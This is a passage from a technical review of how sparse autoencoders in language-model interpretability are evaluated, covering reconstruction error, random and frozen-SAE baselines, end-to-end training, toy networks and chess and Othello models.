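Loss recovered also misses changes in the probabilities of tokens other than the one that came next. Suppose the next word is "Tuesday", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives "Monday" 0.7. If the reconstruction leaves "Tuesday" at 0.2 but moves the 0.7 to "banana", the loss doesn't change and the SAE gets a perfect score. KL divergence would detect the change, and Gurnee (2024) preferred it for this reason in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. One reader of that post replied that some differences on other tokens may be noise that an explanation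 of the model can leave out.

### Comparison with random errors

Gurnee tested whether reconstruction errors damage GPT-2 small's predictions only because of their size, by replacing each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

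The SAE's tendency to underestimate activations, which makes the reconstruction too short, did not explain the gap. Errors building up across a text did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee substituted the reconstruction at a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, but others did far more, with no obvious pattern in which tokens were affected.

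Random errors may do less harm than SAE errors of the same size because they are spread across many directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random error of length 10 typically changes the activation by only about 0.36 (10/√768) along any particular direction. An SAE that misses a feature of strength 10 makes an error of the same length, all along one direction that later layers may read. A reader of Gurnee's post argued on similar grounds that harmful errors could even be a sign that SAEs find roughly the right directions. Gurnee thought this explanation was incomplete because it predicts that SAE errors should nearly always do more harm than random errors of the same size.

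The random points were also an unrealistic comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead gave the error the direction of the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. If activations are sums of true features, this difference is a combination of true features too. Differences between artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones gave similar results.

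An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline moved the activation towards another activation, which subtracts part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction did extra damage, so their own baselines avoid it.

They reproduced Gurnee's gap using errors in uniformly random directions as the baseline. Most of it disappeared when they used the more realistic directions. In layer 6, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as the new baseline did. In other layers the two were generally closer than before, although the match varied considerably. So an SAE's errors are not unusually harmful for their size, at least in the middle of the network. The errors still raise the loss as much as before, because only the baseline has changed.

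### What the errors consist of

If the errors come from features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a larger SAE should remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this idea in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), though only in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. For example, an SAE that had never learned a direction for blue would always leave out the blue part of the activation, and a linear map could predict this missing part exactly.

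The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if it contained features that larger SAEs learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active features was fixed. It raised the loss in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on the unpredictable part alone, it reconstructed poorly, and its features were harder to interpret than those of an SAE trained on the predictable part.

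The encoder seems to explain little of the unpredictable error, unlike in the colour example. Keeping the decoder fixed and searching for better feature activations for each input reduced this error only slightly. Making SAEs larger or improving their encoders may therefore leave some of it in place. SAEs of different sizes also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly, so a small SAE's errors predicted where a larger one would do badly.

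In small models, the usual measure of reconstruction can make the error look smaller than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2. An SAE that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly can explain 99.6% of the total variance. But the other directions hold only 3% of the total, so the missing 0.4% is about a seventh of their variance. Across the models tested, SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance in these other directions unexplained.

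The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In models where the direction dominates, this reduced the damage from substitution by up to 44%. The error on the remaining variance fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by at most 5% in the other models, including GPT-2, so their reconstructions still left out most of what the SAE had missed.

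### Training for the output

Since standard training ignores what an error does to the predictions, Braun and colleagues changed the training loss in 2024. They called their method end-to-end training. During training, the reconstruction passes through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed, and the SAE minimises

KL(original predictions, predictions with the reconstruction) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

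The first term replaces the squared reconstruction error, so errors that don't affect the model's predictions aren't penalized. The second is the usual sparsity penalty.

The comparison used SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 6, chosen because they raised the model's loss by similar amounts when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. Without any replacement, the loss was 3.139. The second end-to-end version in the table has an extra term in its training loss, explained below.

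| Training | Features active per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the predictions equally well. With the same number of active features, end-to-end SAEs increased the loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. A larger standard SAE, or one trained on twice as much text, did not close the gap. The results were similar in other layers and in a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, though Braun and colleagues ran fewer tests on that model. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

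### New routes to the same output

An SAE trained only to preserve the model's predictions might do so by making the model compute them differently. In the network used earlier to illustrate idle pathways, the output is twice the second hidden unit plus the third. Replacing the normal values (x, 0, x) with a reconstruction of (0, x/2, 0) leaves the output unchanged, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the signal now passes through the normally idle second unit instead of the third. Features from such an SAE would affect the output without describing how the model normally produces it.

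Braun and colleagues found that GPT-2 small predicted about as well with a purely end-to-end SAE as with a standard one, but the end-to-end SAE left activations in every later layer much further from their original values. Training the end-to-end SAE from a different random starting point also gave quite different features, so there seem to be many ways to get the same output.

They addressed this by adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers, which produced the third SAE in the table. With this SAE, later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with the standard SAE. Its features were similar from one run to the next and, in automated tests, at least as easy to interpret as standard features. But the penalty only applies to an altered computation if it changes the activations in a later layer, so it would miss one whose effects disappear before then.

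The average loss on web text can also hide damage to particular abilities. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, GPT-2 small lost almost all of its knowledge of cities with this kind of SAE.

Individual features from end-to-end SAEs do not have stronger effects than those from standard SAEs either. Lee and Heimersheim added feature directions to GPT-2 small's activations on text where those features were inactive. In SAEs with about 30 active features per token, directions from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the predictions least. Directions from the end-to-end SAE that also matches later layers had less effect than standard ones for small edits, and the difference shrank as the edits grew. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They suggested that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over the activation space, so more of them point in directions the model is insensitive to. They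 also cautioned that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active features may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of features.

### A shorter correction

Later work suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require learning new features from scratch. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the standard way and added the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. The squared error and the KL divergence are on very different scales, so Karvonen rescaled the KL term at each step to match the squared error. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, the KL term is multiplied by 400.

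This brief correction removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss caused by substitution. In Pythia-160M, it did slightly better than full end-to-end training on the same amount of text, in about half the time. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full training in most comparisons, but did worse when the SAE could use only 20 features at once.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead proposes leaving the SAE unchanged and adjusting the model to work with its reconstructions. This also reduces the damage, but the features then belong to a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to explain. Karvonen found that combining such methods gave little more benefit than the short correction alone, which suggests that they all fix the same error. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so part of the damage from a standard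 SAE may come from features that are slightly miscalibrated rather than missing.

Better predictions after substitution didn't consistently make the features more useful. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen's correction helped ReLU SAEs separate related facts in RAVEL and detect known concepts with single features. But it made them worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, a task based on the gender experiment by Marks and colleagues.

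Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to how features act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3-1B on copying, subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification. Reconstruction error on a prompt was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with mistakes about the direction of the features' combined effect. A direct measure of how well the features' separate effects explain the combined one correlated with those mistakes at 0.27 to 0.43.

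## Checks against known features and random baselines

When a feature fails a causal test in a language model, it may be unclear whether the feature, its label or the test is at fault, because nobody knows the model's true features. These features are known in toy networks and partly known in models that play board games. In any model, researchers can also run the same test on an SAE that had little chance to learn anything and see how much lower it scores.

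### Two true features on one line

Bal's toy network (July 2026) compresses 32 true features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
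|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAEs that reconstructed best recovered the fewest true features. An average input contains fewer than two of the 32 true features, so 13 active features are far more than an SAE needs. With that many directions in a space of only 8 dimensions, it can rebuild almost any activation without finding the directions the network uses.

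Recovery in this sense describes only the decoder. To test whether the matched SAE features affected the network's outputs, Bal presented one true feature at a time, ablated the matching SAE feature, and measured how the outputs changed. Even in an SAE that recovered all 22 true features, two of the matches were causally inert. In both cases, the SAE feature was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so ablating it had no effect.

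This happens because a network with fewer dimensions than features often puts two true features at opposite ends of one direction, as Elhage and colleagues' network did with its two pairs. Suppose one feature, hot, is at (1, 0) and the other, cold, is at (−1, 0). The network's output for each is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, with negative values set to zero. An SAE has a feature whose encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0).

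| Test of the SAE feature | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, ignoring the sign | 1 | 1 |
| Activation when the true feature is present at strength 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the true feature's output after ablation | −1 | 0 |
| Change after steering from (0, 0), with strength 1 for hot and −1 for cold | +1 | +1 |

If a network represents hot and cold as opposite directions and an SAE feature matches hot, the usual similarity score counts the feature as a perfect match for both because it ignores the sign. But a cold input has a dot product of −1 with the encoder direction, which the ReLU turns into zero, so ablating the feature has no effect on that input. Steering bypasses the encoder, so subtracting the decoder direction produces cold just as effectively as adding it produces hot.

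Both inert matches in Bal's good SAE had this cause. In one case, two true features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.9998) and shared a best match. That SAE feature was active whenever the first true feature was present, and ablating it changed the first one's output 535 times as much as the other outputs on average. The SAE feature was never active for the second true feature, but steering it in the negative direction raised the second one's output 310 times as much as the others, compared with a median of 38 for all the features this SAE recovered.

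Bal concludes that the SAE learned one feature for the whole line, and that better training would only make the misleading match more exact. The matching rule allows another explanation. An SAE with 128 features has room for a separate "cold" feature, and a rule that ignores sign would miss it if the "hot" feature aligned even slightly better. In both cases, researchers can catch the problem with little work by checking the sign of the match or whether the SAE feature is active when the true feature is present.

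The toy network represents and outputs the true feature even when the matching SAE feature is inert. Anyone who monitored the SAE feature to detect cold would therefore miss it every time, while someone who used it for steering would notice nothing wrong.

### How common inert matches are

Bal retrained the SAEs with a procedure that gives identical numbers on every run on the same system. The ablation ratio in the table is the change in the matching output divided by the average change in the other outputs. The median includes every match above the threshold, even a few true features that the network had mostly dropped.

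| | 4 active features | 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 | 3 |
| Similarity of the inert matches | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995 |
| Median ablation ratio | 134 | 68 |

All five inert matches came from opposite pairs. On a different operating system, the poorer SAE recovered 19 true features, four of which were inert. The extra one had a similarity of 0.924 and no opposite partner. Its SAE feature repeatedly fell just short of the 13 largest activations, so rounding differences determined whether it was active.

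Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, stating that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar were inert in the poorer SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches were inert, but the 22 include the best match for every true feature, regardless of similarity. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing the bar, with a similarity of 0.92. Few others could have passed, because SAEs with this setting recovered on average about 11% of the 22 true features, which is two or three.

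With the same settings, the repeatable procedure recovered 18. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new procedure leading training to different weights. Because the jump is so large, we shouldn't treat any percentage for the poorer SAE as typical. The 2 of 22 in the good SAE also comes from a single training run, but its cause is clear enough that we expect the same problem wherever a network stores opposite pairs.

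Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2 small, using a public SAE for the residual stream before layer 8. The model's true features are unknown, so for each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a matching SAE feature, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert features among them could be from under 1% to nearly 60%.

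The other results from GPT-2 small were weak too. Ablating a matched feature typically changed the logits of its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts' words, compared with over 100 times in the toy network. One SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that feature has many meanings or the estimated directions were inaccurate. Sixteen prompts are few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, so the SAE may still have features for the 76 concepts without a match.

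### Recovering thousands of true features

Bal's network has few true features. Korznikov and colleagues gave SAEs a more realistic task. They generated activations without a network by adding up true features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions. There were 3,200 true features, with about 20 present at a time. To match, the SAEs had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time.

One experiment compared TopK with three newer designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for every feature, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small sets of features inside larger ones. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found only three directions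 out of 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, so the other designs had learned a different way to reconstruct the same activations.

In real text, some features are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues imitated this by letting the frequencies range from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A true feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make an SAE learn it.

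These true features occur independently of one another, unlike features in language. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again matched the true directions best, and the other designs scored much lower. This test has no network after the SAE, so it can't show whether a recovered direction has any effect. It is still relevant to causal claims because an SAE can rebuild most of the activation with directions that are not the true ones, and ablating one of those would remove a mixture of several variables.

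### Chess and Othello

Board games fall between toy data and language. Researchers train a transformer on lists of moves without showing it the board, but can work out the position after every move themselves. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two such models, each with 8 layers and 512 dimensions. One learned chess, and the other learned Othello, in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and the Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves.

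They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the SAE feature that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged those best detection scores. For board reconstruction, they selected every feature that had some fact about the board hold at least 95% of the time when it was active, then predicted the whole board from whichever of those features were active. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

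| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores shows how SAEs divide up the board. A feature that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 never falsely signals a knight on f3, but it misses the knight whenever the pawn is absent. If the SAE has no better detector for that knight, the SAE's coverage score is low, but the feature still helps to reconstruct the board. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives this as the reason for adding the second score, since earlier work had looked for single features that detect one state of one square and had found only 33 out of 192.

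Ablating one knight feature would therefore leave the model with the same information in most positions. The probes' near-perfect scores also show that the model holds board information that the SAE features don't capture cleanly.

Both scores compare activations with the board and involve no intervention. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a more recent paper, also measured activations without intervening. It tracked how far an Othello model's activations move from one turn to the next and used unusual changes to detect illegal moves. The detector scored 0.68 on the residual stream, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.75 on the activations of the best of eight SAE designs. Some SAEs therefore make information about the rules easier to detect, although picking the best of eight favours the SAEs. The paper leaves causal claims to future work.

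### Editing a chess model's board

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer chess model, let it choose a piece to move, and then tried to edit the residual stream so that the model would behave as if that piece were gone. They scored the edits by the share of probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece.

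| Edit | Probability on legal moves for the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Directions from SAE features | About 41% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 88.8% |

The 41% that the abstract describes as a success rate for SAE-based edits is only trivially higher than the score with no edit, though the difference is statistically significant. The model normally gives about 60% of its probability to its most likely move. If the piece that makes this move disappears, that 60% is on an illegal move, but most of the other 40% or so is still on legal moves.

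The probe's success shows that the model uses the board information in its residual stream, and that an edit along a single direction can change that information. Random edits of the same length left the model's top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's edits, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

It's less clear that the SAE features caused the failure. Davis and colleagues built directions from many features at once instead of editing individual features. They decoded either the weights of a probe trained on the SAE's activations or the difference between average feature activations with and without the piece. Probe weights that detect a piece well may not give a good direction for removing it. And because an SAE's decoder is linear, decoding the difference between averages gives roughly the difference between the network's own average activations,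 as long as the SAE reconstructs them well. Davis and colleagues didn't try that simpler edit without the SAE, so averaging might have failed by itself.

Zhang (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using a model trained on the smaller 6 × 6 version of Othello. Simple rules about the game almost perfectly predicted 35.8% of the SAE features in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. Zhang then intervened on SAE features in two experiments, one on earlier moves and one on the board state, and concluded that the features drive the model's predictions.

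The two experiments give direct causal evidence in a setting where the labels can be checked exactly, but two are too few to show how typical these features are. Zhang also trained the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, so finding an effect on the output is a less independent test than it would be for SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations.

Results from board-game models, good or bad, may not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in one 128-dimensional Othello model, the number of features active at once in late MLP layers came close to 128. Bricken and colleagues typically found 10 to 20 active in a language model's 512-neuron layer. Every one of the 64 squares on an Othello board is either occupied or empty at each turn, so there may be much less sparsity for an SAE to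 exploit.

### Shuffled and untrained networks

An SAE might find clear features in a network that has learned nothing, if those features come from the text. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the same numbers in each matrix but destroys the arrangement learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that explanation scores effectively separated the trained model from the shuffled one.

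Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the weights from before training, and also replaced trained weights with random ones of the same average size and spread, either keeping the trained embeddings or replacing them too. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then judged whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature.

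In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with the one-layer result and weakens the objection for the small models used in most of the early causal experiments.

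Random networks can have clear features because they don't destroy the structure of their input. If an activation is x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

When an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random weight matrix changes the directions but leaves the same few coefficients active. If one of those coefficients stands for the word "apple", an SAE can still find an "apple" feature after the multiplication, and someone can explain it perfectly. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with a nonlinearity may even make activations sparser.

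The features of trained and random models do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, with features tied to one or a few tokens. This fits the board-game table, where an SAE trained on a model with random weights had almost no ability to reconstruct the board. The position of every piece has to be computed from the whole game, whereas the name of the last move is in the input.

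None of these comparisons involves an intervention. Ablating a feature in an untrained network would also change its logits, because they depend on the activation whether or not the network has learned anything. But the network's predictions would be useless before and after the ablation. A change in the logits therefore shows that a feature is useful only if the change makes correct predictions worse or alters them in the way the feature's label implies.

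Agreement between SAEs should also be compared with a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the decoder directions of SAEs trained from different starting points. With limited training, their similarity was within 1.5% of that between random sets of directions, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. Longer training raised the similarity. This objection doesn't apply to the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, because those features had to have a similarity of at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 25,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15.

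### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B rather than the smaller models. An ordinary SAE starts with random encoder and decoder directions and learns both. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions and learns only the conditions for using them. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions and learns only the activation thresholds and what each feature adds to the reconstruction. A soft-frozen SAE learns everything, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

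The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 of 73,728 features active. The editing test, RAVEL, requires an edit to change one fact about a city without changing the others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
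| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline comparison for causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72, applies only to the soft-frozen SAE, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Soft-frozen features were also nearly as easy to explain as ordinary ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

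The editing score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves the other facts alone but never changes the target. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14, and the frozen decoder only about 0.05.

The trained SAEs scored significantly higher on editing in 20 of 30 comparisons across two designs, two models and three layers. Of the other ten, six involved soft-frozen SAEs and four came from one design on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so there was almost nothing to compare. On layer 12, where editing worked best, the trained SAEs beat every SAE with a fully frozen encoder or decoder.

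### How random a soft-frozen SAE is

The challenge to causal claims therefore rests mainly on the soft-frozen SAE, and its directions are far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given true feature f. The SAE can turn it into

0.8r + 0.6f

which has length one, obeys the limit, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

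Korznikov and colleagues argue that the SAE can't have found the true features, because the chance that any given true feature lies within the allowed distance of some starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This effectively rules out a similarity of 0.8 or more between a true feature and any starting direction, but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work.

Partial matches are even more useful in the editing test. As in Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment, researchers train a mask on labelled examples to choose which features to swap. Suppose the mask finds ten features that each lean towards the same true feature in this way. If the edit adds all ten at strength 1, their learned parts sum to 10 × 0.6 = 6. Their random parts point in different directions, so they sum to a length of only about √10 × 0.8, or 2.5. The combined edit therefore points mostly along the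 true feature, although no single SAE feature does.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. A minimum similarity of 0.95 allowed the directions to shift towards a true feature by at most about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, still most of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's score. Partial learning could still explain this result, but it would have to depend more on which features are chosen and how they are combined.

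The fully frozen SAEs are also partly trained, since only the encoder or the decoder is frozen. With a frozen decoder, the encoder learns which of 73,728 random directions to combine for each activation. With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random projection of the activation, and the decoder learns what the model's activations have in common when that projection is large. Their scores show how well an SAE can do with only one half trained, so a narrow gap between them and a fully trained SAE's score doesn't mean that the fully trained SAE has learned nothing.

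These replies defend SAEs as sets of directions better than they defend single features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers label, ablate and steer features one at a time. If a soft-frozen SAE can match a trained one in editing, a high editing score is not evidence that any single feature has the meaning on its label. When Korznikov and colleagues used five features instead of one to detect a concept, the trained SAE's accuracy rose to 0.849 and the best frozen SAE's to 0.797, so training helped groups of features somewhat more than it helped single ones.

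### What a causal claim has to beat

Making no edit is the weakest baseline, and the SAE-based edits in the chess model barely outperformed it. Editing along a random direction of the same length is a stronger baseline but still a weak one. These random edits almost never changed the model's top move, so edits along nearly any direction related to the board would have outperformed them. An SAE trained on an untrained network can show whether features reflect what the model learned, but it is a weak baseline for interventions because the untrained network makes no sensible predictions to disrupt.

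If an SAE has found variables the model uses, its features should have larger and more specific effects than those of a frozen SAE trained on the same activations. Researchers should choose features from both SAEs in the same way and make the same number of edits of the same size. If they pick the best of 73,728 trained features, they should compare it with the best of 73,728 frozen features, because the best of so many may look impressive by luck. They should also test features one at a time and predict from each label which logits will change, because a trained mask can produce a successful edit by combining features that mean little individually.

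Makelov and colleagues came close to this comparison with a control in GPT-2 small that froze the SAEs' decoder directions at random values. The frozen SAEs performed about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on web text, but they had the advantage of being trained on the task's own prompts. A fairer comparison would train both on web text.
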